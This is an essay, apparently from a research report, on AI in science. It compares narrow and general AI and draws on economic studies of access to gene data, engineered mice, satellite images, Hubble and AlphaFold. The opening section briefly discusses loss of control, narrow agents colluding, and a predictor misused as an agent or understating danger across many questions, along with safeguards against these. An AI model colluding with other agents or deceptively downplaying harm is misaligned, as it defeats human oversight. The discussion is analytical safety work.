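Narrow systems are probably safer when the concern is loss of control. A weather model, for example, cannot plan. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about narrow agents. They think people might be able to operate these agents safely if their abilities are limited tightly enough, but the agents could still collude with one another.

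The argument leaves out the harm that tools without goals can do. Chainsaws injure people, and a narrow system trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen. Scientist AI has a version of this problem, as its designers acknowledge. A user could ask it how to build a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and feeding back the results. Its designers propose having the system estimate the chance that an answer will cause harm, and withhold the answer if that chance is above some threshold.

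In mid-2026, Bengio's group published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so nothing pushes it towards such a pattern. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the proof does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor. The experiments proposed to test the assumptions have not yet been run.

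Bengio's worries have since shifted. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin, according to Wiblin's summary, that catastrophic misuse and extreme concentration of power may now be more likely than accidental loss of control. This is a stronger objection to Hassabis's ideal than to AlphaFold, because twenty years of general AI inside one laboratory would give whoever ran it a great deal of power. Bengio would prefer a coalition of countries to share control, because a single company or government is too easy to capture.

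### Who would pay

Training a narrow system is cheap. Philipp Dubach, a commentator who thinks the chatbot race has deprived science of resources, estimates in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (2026) that one AlphaFold 2 training run cost less than $1 million. He puts the first round of the US government's Genesis Mission at $320 million, enough for 32 training runs the size of Evo 2's. Salaries and data cost far more than the runs, but governments have paid for scientific data before.

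The usual reply is that general models earn the money that pays for the science. Hassabis leans this way, and Fortune lists why commercial success is vital for keeping resources like AlphaFold free among the themes of its interview with him. Dubach disagrees, citing Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Bell Labs won ten Nobel Prizes while the monopoly protected it, but after the break-up of 1984 its research staff fell from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002. He concludes that good research needs protection from commerce. This is only one case, and the telecoms crash of 2001 falls in the same period. However, the timing of AlphaFold supports his view, since DeepMind built it with Google's money before Google had a chatbot to sell.

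It is harder to say whether Google could have gone on like that. Its money came largely from search advertising, and Hassabis now believes Google has to disrupt its own search business before someone else does. If Google had stayed out of general AI, it might have lost the income that paid for AlphaFold. OpenAI and Anthropic never had such an income.

Bengio's Scientist AI differs because it is a general system, with the costs of one. LawZero has raised just over $35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation for scientific uses, but a version at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. For now, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and adapt existing open-weight models, though adapted models lose the mathematical guarantees. Critics worry that the full version will arrive too late to matter.

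### Whether developers would hold back

Bengio describes the race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both wait and 1 if both race, while one that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. If racing alone brings only 2, perhaps because the developer fears an accident, each will wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. Hassabis talks as though DeepMind were in this second situation.

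In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls that Hassabis warned against "moving fast and breaking things" in November 2022. By Hassabis's account, DeepMind had systems fairly close to ChatGPT and had chosen not to release them. A few weeks after his warning, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google treated this as an emergency and stopped waiting, and Hassabis ended up in charge of all its AI, including consumer products. Hassabis believes that OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a research experiment and did not expect it to spread as it did, which would mean that the race started without great ambition on OpenAI's part.

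Bengio and colleagues conclude that only global coordination can get developers out of this. Hassabis has come to a similar view, and in July 2026 he called for a global watchdog led by the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) also reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, then released it to the public after testing with the Commerce Department. A government can therefore delay a release, but the developer can keep using the model internally in the meantime, and the delay doesn't require it to build more narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold.

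### Who would pick the problems

Hassabis looks for "root node" problems, whose solution would open whole new branches of research. Besides protein structure, his examples include fusion, weather, materials and mathematics. The list is sensible, but the problems on it also had to meet his three conditions, so it favours fields with good data and a clear score. Choosing problems this way is reasonable for a laboratory, but as a plan for AI in science generally, it would leave out fields where nobody has yet worked out what to measure.

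AlphaFold is weaker evidence of DeepMind's skill at choosing problems than it might seem. Hassabis first heard of the protein-folding problem as a student at Cambridge in the 1990s, from a biologist friend who was obsessed with it. Biologists had already defined the question and how to test answers to it, so DeepMind was relying on their judgement as well as its own. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and said in early 2026 that AI systems could not yet do it as human experts can. If he is right, a small central group would be poorly placed to choose the problems by itself, although it could take nominations from outside, as observatories do.

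### What Hassabis says and does now

The plan to build narrow systems first also assumed that general ones would be slow to arrive. Hassabis told Abram that he and his colleagues had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, turned out to be enough with some reinforcement learning. General models could therefore read, summarise and brainstorm before anyone had built most of the narrow systems he had in mind.

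He now runs Gemini, and he expects general models like it to form the backbone of AGI, which he thinks is probably a few years away. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, he said that making the models larger still brings substantial returns. He also thinks general release speeds up progress, gives the public technology only three to six months behind what the labs have, and lets millions of users find faults that no internal test would. But he told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he worries about a race to the bottom between the leading labs.

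DeepMind has also kept building narrow systems, including the recent AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of DNA mutations. Hassabis hopes to add the search methods of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to general models and use the combination to design materials and chips. He still says the slower path would have been better, but that "we have to deal with the world as we find it".

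## Natural experiments: what happened when earlier research tools were opened or closed

Nobody can observe how science would have gone over the past decade if general models had been kept in the lab, as Hassabis would have liked. But the owners of other research tools have changed who could use them, sometimes suddenly, and economists have measured what scientists did next.

A natural experiment is a past event that changed conditions for some cases but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how those cases would have turned out anyway. If outcomes in the two groups followed the same trend before the event and diverged only afterwards, the event probably caused the difference.

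### Celera's genes

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new DNA sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The earlier American rule had allowed six months. In 1998 Celera, a new company led by Craig Venter, set out to sequence the whole genome in three years, and the public project brought its deadline forward to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped, while the public project carried on and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

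In the meantime, the company Celera controlled a known set of human genes, on terms similar to those of a hosted AI model. Anyone could view the data on its website after agreeing not to commercialise it or pass it on, and academics could use it in their papers. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to turn a gene into a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers signed up even though they knew the data would be free by 2003.

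In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010; final version 2013), Williams followed these genes for the rest of the decade. Her data covered 27,882 genes, of which 1,682 (about 6%) were Celera's. She counted the papers linking each gene to a trait or disease, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. By 2009, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

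That comparison is unfair to Celera because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less interesting on average. Williams found that researchers had published fewer papers on Celera's genes long before anyone sequenced them. When she adjusted for each gene's publication record from 1970 to 2000, the gap shrank to between 20% and 30%.

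She then compared the number of papers on each gene before and after it left Celera's control. A gene gained about 0.11 papers a year afterwards, which is a lot when the average gene had only two papers in nine years. Finally, she compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced, so which genes spent the extra year under Celera's terms was close to random.

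This last comparison is the most convincing of the three. Oddly, the number of papers published each year on the 2003 genes soon caught up with the number on the 2002 genes, but knowledge of what the 2003 genes do stayed about a year behind for as long as Williams could follow it. One year of restriction seems to have caused a lasting loss of about one year of findings.

None of this shows that science would have been better off without Celera. Many observers believe that the public project sped up because Celera entered the race. A 25% loss on 6% of genes comes to about 1.5% of research on all genes, and probably less, since these genes were less studied. Having the whole genome two years early could easily be worth more than that. Williams makes no claim about Celera's overall effect. She concludes only that, once Celera had done the work, it might have been better for somebody to pay it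 a lump sum and put the sequences in the public domain. A government could make the same offer for a finished scientific model.

### Why gene patents did less damage

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Sampat and Williams asked a similar question about gene patents and got a different answer. They linked the exact gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would again have been misleading. Instead, they compared granted applications with rejected ones and used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. On average, the patents had no important effect on later work.

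Both results can be true, because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent applicant has to disclose the sequence. Other scientists can then look it up, compare it with their own data and send it to a colleague, and academics often take little notice of patents when they plan experiments. Celera's contract restricted the data itself. A researcher could look at a sequence but could not copy it into a shared database, and a company had to start negotiating before it knew whether the gene was worth anything. This explanation is an inference, since neither study varied disclosure and ownership separately. The averages could also hide some patents that did real damage.

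If this is right, owning a tool does much less harm to later research than withholding it. A developer that patents a scientific method and publishes the details gives others something to build on. A developer that keeps a model internal offers less than Celera did, because outsiders cannot access the model even under restrictive terms.

### Engineered mice

The wage model of Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein predicts that an owner's control reduces the variety of research as well as the amount. Counts of papers per gene cannot measure variety, but some laboratory mice made it possible to test that part of the prediction.

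In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. "Onco" mice, developed at Harvard, carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. "Cre-lox" mice have a gene that researchers can switch off in a chosen tissue. A laboratory that wanted either was supposed to sign a licence that required yearly progress reports to DuPont, limited informal sharing with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of revenue from any commercial product. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents. The University of Utah held a patent on a third method, which deletes or "knocks out" a gene, but never enforced it.

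In July 1998 and July 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop its claims on academic users. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine that breeds research mice, could then supply the DuPont mice under a simple licence.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, counted 432,083 citations up to 2006 to 2,171 papers that had each introduced one new mouse. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations roughly measure use. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the others were knock-out mice or natural mutants, whose terms did not change. After a two-year allowance for publication delays, yearly citations to the DuPont mice rose by 30% relative to the rest. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

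To see whether the research also became more varied, Murray and colleagues split the citations by whether the author, institution, journal or keyword had appeared before in work on the same mouse.

| Feature of the citing paper | Change where it was new to the mouse | Change where it was already linked to the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
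| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Keyword | +26% | −8% (not significant) |

Established topics did not grow. The extra work came mostly from newcomers, and it used the mice in subjects where nobody had used them before. Such new uses normally become rarer the longer ago a mouse was first described. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) covers mice first described between 1992 and 1994. New keywords kept declining for the knock-out mice but rose again after 1999 for the DuPont mice.

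The effects also differed between the two kinds of DuPont mouse. The Jackson Laboratory's director had announced in 1992 that he would hand out Onco mice without a licence, so academics could already get them, although they risked a lawsuit if they did anything commercial. The 1999 agreement mainly removed that risk, and citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic ones. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. When they became available, citations in basic journals more than doubled and applied ones did not change. Difficulty getting the tool seems to have held back exploration, while the owner's claims on the results seem to have held back applications. An AI developer controls both, by deciding who can use a model and by writing the terms of service.

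The Cre-lox result rests on only 28 mice, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain. The overall estimate also depends on the method. *Économie de la science* (Aghion 2016), presented at the Collège de France, allows the DuPont mice to have their own underlying trend. This reduces the immediate jump in citations to about 15%, followed by a further rise of about 5% a year. The effect is still positive, and there was no sign of a rise before the agreements.

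Companies usually defend restrictions by arguing that nobody will build tools only to give them away. The published version of the mouse study, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This suggests that openness does not discourage academics, who mostly make mice for their own research. It is much weaker evidence about companies that develop tools, because DuPont had already paid for its technology when it gave up the restrictions, while an AI developer would still be deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its next model.

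### Shared collections and satellite images

Access is only part of what makes a research tool usable. From the 1960s to the 1990s, dozens of supposedly different human cell lines were really HeLa cells, which had contaminated other cultures. HeLa cells all descend from one woman, Henrietta Lacks. A biologist who got one of these mislabelled lines easily and for free would still have been studying the wrong cells.

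Biological resource centres, which are libraries of cell lines, microbes and DNA, deal with this problem by checking materials as well as distributing them. Their effect on citations is hard to measure because they tend to collect material that already matters, so papers connected with them would be cited more anyway. Stern and Furman (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, therefore looked at materials that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to how well the original papers were doing.

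One study compared 108 papers whose materials moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia with 108 similar papers whose materials stayed where they were. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 57% to 135% after the move. The increase was 116% for papers from lesser-known journals and 70% for those from leading journals. Perhaps readers already trusted papers in leading journals, so the collection's backing added less.

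These effects are much larger than those of the mouse agreements, and the certification may account for some of the difference. Stern and Furman cannot separate its effect from that of easier access, because the centre provides both at once. This is a reason to doubt that access to AI would by itself bring gains of the same size. A chatbot that anybody can use, but whose answers come with no dependable check, provides access without certification.

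None of these studies shows much about which scientists gain when a tool becomes cheaper. Satellite images provide better evidence. The US government's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing them. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share images with one another. A typical study covers three places and needs at least two images of each to show change. Six images would have cost $26,400 before 1995. Afterwards they would have cost $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

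*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) maps about 24,000 Landsat papers published up to 2005 to the part of the Earth each one studied. It compares areas that had many clear images by 1985 with areas that had few because of cloud or technical faults. The policy change gave scientists more to work with in the well-photographed areas, and after 1995 the number of papers on those areas roughly tripled relative to the others.

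The tripling is less dramatic than it sounds, because the average area, a square about 115 miles across, produced only 0.15 papers a year, or about one every seven years. The chance that an area had any paper in a given year rose by about half, which is probably a better guide to the size of the change.

The spread of the web and the rapid growth of Chinese science in the same years could also have contributed to the effect. Nagaraj and colleagues still found the effect after excluding all the Chinese areas, and Landsat papers grew faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences. They cannot say how much of the gain came from the lower price and how much from the freedom to share, because both changes happened at the same time.

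Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately. The newcomers tended to study neglected places near their homes, and they introduced new subjects. One paper used Landsat in Sichuan to study the freshwater snails that spread an infectious disease. A company in California choosing research topics could have learned about those snails only if it had a reason to look for them. The government went further in 2008 and put the images online for free. Downloads rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, and the European Copernicus programme adopted a similar policy.

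The openness in these studies was often quite modest. A single image still cost $2,500 in the period that Nagaraj and colleagues call the open era, and laboratories still paid a small fee for a mouse. The gains came from cheaper, simpler access and the right to share, most of which a well-run hosted AI service could provide. The studies are therefore weak evidence for open weights in particular.

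They probably also overstate the gain to science as a whole. Each compares some tools with others, so a biologist who switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse would count as an increase for one and a decrease for the other. Such switching does not so easily explain the variety of the new work, because it would not by itself put existing types of mice to new uses.

### Central ownership with outside questions: the Hubble telescope

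Celera and DuPont each set the terms on which outsiders could use a tool. Observatories also have a single owner, but their committees of astronomers let outsiders choose their research questions.

NASA built the Hubble Space Telescope with the European Space Agency, and the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore runs its observing programme. The institute invites proposals about once a year, and astronomers from any country can apply. Panels of other astronomers rank the proposals, and the institute's director makes the final selection on their advice. Applicants usually ask for several times as many hours as the telescope has available. Since 2018 the panels have not seen applicants' names, so being well known no longer helps an applicant.

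The director can also allot up to 10% of Hubble's time. Much of this goes to events that cannot wait for the next round, such as an exploding star. In December 1995 the director used it to point Hubble for ten days at a patch of sky that looked almost empty, though some astronomers had advised against it. The picture, the Hubble Deep Field, showed about 3,000 galaxies, and the institute released the data to everyone within weeks. This is a good argument for leaving the owner of an instrument a small share of its time, especially if the owner publishes what it finds.

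Astronomers who win time on Hubble through the panels normally have the data to themselves for six months, down from a year. The delay protects the person who had the idea. The data then go into a public archive, where anyone can use them to study questions the original team did not think of. Other astronomers now write more papers from Hubble's archive than the original teams do from their own data.

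Many particle accelerators allot beam time through similar panels. The US Department of Energy's X-ray and neutron facilities also charge researchers the full cost of their beam time if they want to keep their results private, and nothing if they intend to publish.

An AI developer could copy most of this. It could reserve a share of the computing power behind an internal model, let outside panels allocate it, keep a tenth for projects it chooses, and require publication after six months. Scientists would still choose the questions and publish the answers, while the weights would stay with the company, which could refuse dangerous projects.

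The arrangement suits researchers who can write a good proposal, such as a mathematician with a conjecture or a group with a large dataset, better than a biologist who wants to try a half-formed idea right away. The mouse study suggests that a lot of new research starts with people like the biologist, who would be deterred by even a modest upfront burden, and writing a proposal is such a burden. Hubble-style allocation would therefore work best alongside a general release, for the few models or very large jobs that a developer cannot offer to everyone.

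### How AI differs from mice, genes and telescopes

Researchers could do much the same with a Cre-lox mouse in 2006 as in 1996, but leading AI models improve every few months. This could make restricting them either more or less harmful. Celera's lead ended for good in 2003, whereas a developer that always keeps its newest model internal renews its lead with each generation. The lost year that Williams found could then become a permanent lag. But the lag may be short. Hassabis puts it at three to six months, and scientists who cannot use one company's model can often use a rival's that is nearly as good. Rapid improvement is also a problem for a Hubble-style system, because if panels took nine months to allot time on a model, a better one might already be on general release.

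Mice and gene sequences are useful only if somebody does the research. When DuPont's licence deterred a laboratory, DuPont did not run the experiment itself, so that line of research usually went unexplored. A developer whose model can do much of the work could pursue some of the research that outsiders would have done. The estimates from the mouse and gene studies may therefore exaggerate what science loses when a developer keeps a mathematics model internal. They should apply better to experimental biology, where a model can do less of the work alone.

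The owner of a capable model could also use it to compete with its users. Among other terms, DuPont's unpopular licence required yearly progress reports. The owner of a hosted model can learn far more from users' questions than DuPont could from those reports, unless a contract or the design of the service prevents it.

Misuse is the largest gap in the comparison. A cancer-prone mouse, a human gene sequence or an old photograph of a forest gives very little help to someone who wants to cause mass harm, so the economists could sensibly leave that risk out. An estimate of the benefit of wider access to a model that can give expert advice on viruses has to subtract something for misuse, and these studies don't show how much. The mouse agreements suggest that a light check need not hold research back much. Scientists still had to sign a one-page form and their universities needed a licence, but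 research on the mice grew by about 30%.

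## AlphaFold: what open and restricted release did

AlphaFold, unlike mice and satellite images, is an AI system, and DeepMind has released it on two different sets of terms. In 2021 it gave away AlphaFold 2, along with hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. In May 2024 it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without releasing the code, and restricted how outsiders could use the system. DeepMind chose the problem both times, so the two releases differ mainly in openness.

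### How DeepMind built AlphaFold 2

DeepMind picked protein structure prediction partly because success would be easy to recognise, as John Moult, who co-founded the CASP prediction contest, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026). Since 1994, the contest's organisers have gathered structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and entrants have tried to predict them from the sequences. Assessors lay each prediction over the real structure and score it:

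$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here P<sub>d</sub> is the percentage of amino acids within d ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids inside the four distance limits scores 87.5, and assessors treat a score of 90 as roughly as accurate as an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016 (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020.

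AlphaFold 2 gets most of its information from evolution. It searches public databases for related sequences in other organisms and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. A neural network turns these patterns into a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It revises the table repeatedly to make the distances consistent in three dimensions. For example, if A is next to B and B is next to C, A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and moves the pieces into place. The system then feeds the result back through the network a few more times.

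The network can also use the known structure of a similar protein, but it does nearly as well without one. It can therefore give useful predictions for proteins unlike any whose structures laboratories have solved.

DeepMind built on other researchers' idea of predicting a protein's shape from its evolution. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, by a researcher who joined the field in 2017 and writes as couteiral, describes a decade of slow work on that idea before 2020. Public laboratories supplied the training data. DeepMind added a large full-time team, a lot of computing power and a better neural network.

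DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but did not release the code for more than seven months. Meanwhile, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, partly from what DeepMind had said in public. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but far better than older methods, and the two papers came out on the same day in July 2021. Academic groups might have matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy on their own within a few years, but this is a guess, because Baker's group built RoseTTAFold already knowing that the problem was solvable and roughly how.

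DeepMind also affected the groups it competed with. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studies academic laboratories in CASP after the first AlphaFold's success in 2018. According to Hill and Stein, those led by life science specialists responded by hiring more computer scientists.

### The 2021 release

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and weights. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory also opened a free database of predicted structures, starting with almost all human proteins. Most biologists probably gained more from the database than from the code, because they could look up a structure without running the model.

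DeepMind allowed only non-commercial use of the weights until January 2022 and never released the training code. It also left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons, though anyone who installed the program could run it on a viral sequence.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which used the predictions, had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. Nobody had solved the structure of another protein, Tmem81, or connected the protein with reproduction. AlphaFold's predicted structure led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea.

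Estimates of how many scientists use AlphaFold 2 depend heavily on how use is defined. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite it and more than 200,000 that incorporate elements of it in their methods. The second number can exceed the first only if it includes papers that draw on AlphaFold through another paper without citing it directly. Hill and Stein looked only at papers that expert curators have linked to particular proteins, and found that about 2% cited one of the core AlphaFold papers by 2024. Almost no paper in any field is cited by that large a share of the literature, but 2% is far from universal use, even allowing for biologists who look up a structure and don't cite it.

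### Why laboratories kept solving structures

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after AlphaFold's release. Laboratories kept spending $100,000 and a year or more on determining a structure, even though a computer could predict one in minutes. They deposited structures at the same rate as before, or slightly faster, and the leading journals kept publishing them. Over 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

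Structural biologists have good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments, though they may also simply prefer the work they trained for. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), cited by Hill and Stein, compared about 100 AlphaFold predictions with experiments and found that roughly 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, whereas chemists often want to know the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

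The predictions did make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a detector records the intensity of the scattered waves but not their phases, and researchers need both to reconstruct the protein. The usual solution is "molecular replacement", which uses a similar known structure as a first guess. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. When researchers used molecular replacement on proteins with no similar solved structure and recorded the starting model, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

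### Did scientists explore more widely?

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 sent scientists towards unfamiliar proteins or back to familiar ones. Hill and Stein describe it as a "floodlight" that drew scientists to neglected proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, report that experimenters moved closer to what they already knew. Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026), which Hill and Stein summarise, covers the same experimenters. The fourth study is *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group.

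| Study | Comparison | Main result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without and with an experimental structure before July 2021 | Research papers on the unsolved proteins rose 16–25% relative to the others | Towards less-studied proteins |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well and badly | Experimental structures rose 41% for fully covered proteins, but first structures of new proteins did not rise | Towards familiar proteins |
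| Qian | Proteins within narrow classes, by AlphaFold's confidence | Experimenters moved away from very well-predicted proteins | Towards proteins AlphaFold predicts less well |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 and other structural biologists | Users submitted 45–49% more structures | Towards more unusual structures |

Hill and Stein's comparison works because a prediction adds little to what biologists know about a protein with a good experimental structure. For the other 92% of their 546,646 proteins, it was the first structure anyone had. The solved proteins were much more popular to begin with, averaging 4.8 papers each from 2017 to 2020 against 0.55 for the unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compare growth rates:

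$$E[\text{papers}] = \exp(\alpha + \lambda U + \tau A + \kappa\, U A)$$

U is 1 for a protein without an earlier structure, and A is 1 for 2022 and later. The effect of interest is κ, which is 0.201 when a paper on several proteins counts as a fraction for each. This is a relative increase of e<sup>0.201</sup> − 1, or 22%. The two groups followed similar trends before the release, and by 2024 the increase had grown to between 35% and 40%. Papers on proteins without an earlier structure were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less plausible.

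These figures measure a shift in attention, not an increase in total research. The estimate of τ is about −0.5, so the number of counted papers on solved proteins fell by almost 40% after the release, while the number on unsolved proteins fell by less. The most likely reason is that curators take years to catch up with new papers. If curators process work on obscure proteins first, the shift towards those proteins is smaller than it looks.

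Both studies could be right, because Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures, while Mohnen and Gans counted only structures. A cell biologist may use a prediction to start work on a little-studied protein, while a crystallographer uses one to study a well-known protein in more detail. Mohnen and Gans found that follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, many of which showed a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule. Structures from new protein families and structures with new folds became less common.

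That decline could hurt later AI systems, which will be trained on the structures laboratories deposit now. A laboratory that solves an unusual protein with few known relatives bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model. More direction would help here. A public funder could pay for structures from neglected families and let laboratories choose the rest.

Qian finds experimenters moving away from the very best-predicted proteins, especially where few other scientists want the structure, whereas Mohnen and Gans find more experimental work on well-predicted proteins. Across all experimental structures, Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence had dropped by only one point, against a typical spread of more than ten points, so any move away from well-predicted proteins must have been small overall.

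Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's evidence is weaker because scientists choose whether to use AlphaFold. Ambitious laboratories are more likely both to adopt a new tool and to solve unusual structures. Matching users with non-users by field, location and publication history removes only some of this difference. The Innovation Growth Lab also had support from Google DeepMind, although it kept full control of the method and the report. Mohnen and Gans's design is more convincing on whether experimental structures became more novel.

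### Productivity, medicine and who gained

Even Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate only a modest gain in the number of papers. Researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers than other structural biologists. Laboratories linked to it published 5.1% more, and those that used it in their methods published 11.5% more. Nobody found such a gain for other leading techniques of the period, so AlphaFold 2 probably helped those laboratories publish more, though the best-run laboratories may also have been the first to use it.

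The medical effects are less clear. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article and were cited 37% more often in patents. But researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 had no significant increase in clinical citations. In a later commentary, the Innovation Growth Lab calls the effect on applied work moderate and mixed.

Hill and Stein looked at an early step in drug discovery, where chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins, but their data fit anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a third, so they can't rule out an increase as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep many of these tests private. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists first have to work out what these proteins do, since chemists have little reason to target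 a protein with no known role in disease.

Free access benefited some researchers more than others. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that protein structure papers had leading authors with more years of experience on average after AlphaFold. According to Hill and Stein, Yu also found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it and that the gap in citations between them and everyone else widened. The cheaper Landsat images had the opposite effect. However, *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, an exploratory study, found that papers using the AlphaFold database involved fewer institutions. A small laboratory that can look up a structure may no longer need a partner to determine it.

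### AlphaFold 3 and the open letter

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs, which made it far more useful for designing medicines than earlier versions. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, also owned by Alphabet.

The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run. Outsiders could use the system only through a free website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day. They could enter their own protein sequences but had to choose small molecules from a short list of common ones, so a chemist could not use the website to predict how a new compound would bind.

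More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* that month. They pointed out that readers could not test one of the paper's central claims, that the system could predict how new drug-like molecules bind. The limit of ten predictions a day was also too low to check the other claims thoroughly or to use the system on a large scale. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and many groups would have to do the same work. The signatories also accused *Nature* of ignoring its own rule that authors must share code. Roland Dunbrack, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked for the code but not received it.

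Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the journal sometimes makes exceptions to its rule and considers several factors, including biosecurity. An editorial added that companies fund most of the world's research and development but publish little of it in journals, so editors should work with them to bring more of it through peer review. That is a good argument for publishing company research but a less convincing defence of this paper, because reviewers could do only part of the checking that makes peer review worthwhile.

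Commercial interests explain the pattern of restrictions better than safety does, though safety may have contributed. The restriction on new molecules protected the part of the system that Isomorphic needed for its business. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic. The role of biosecurity is hard to judge. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 specialists in biosecurity, research and industry before the launch, and a newly invented molecule could be a poison as easily as a medicine.

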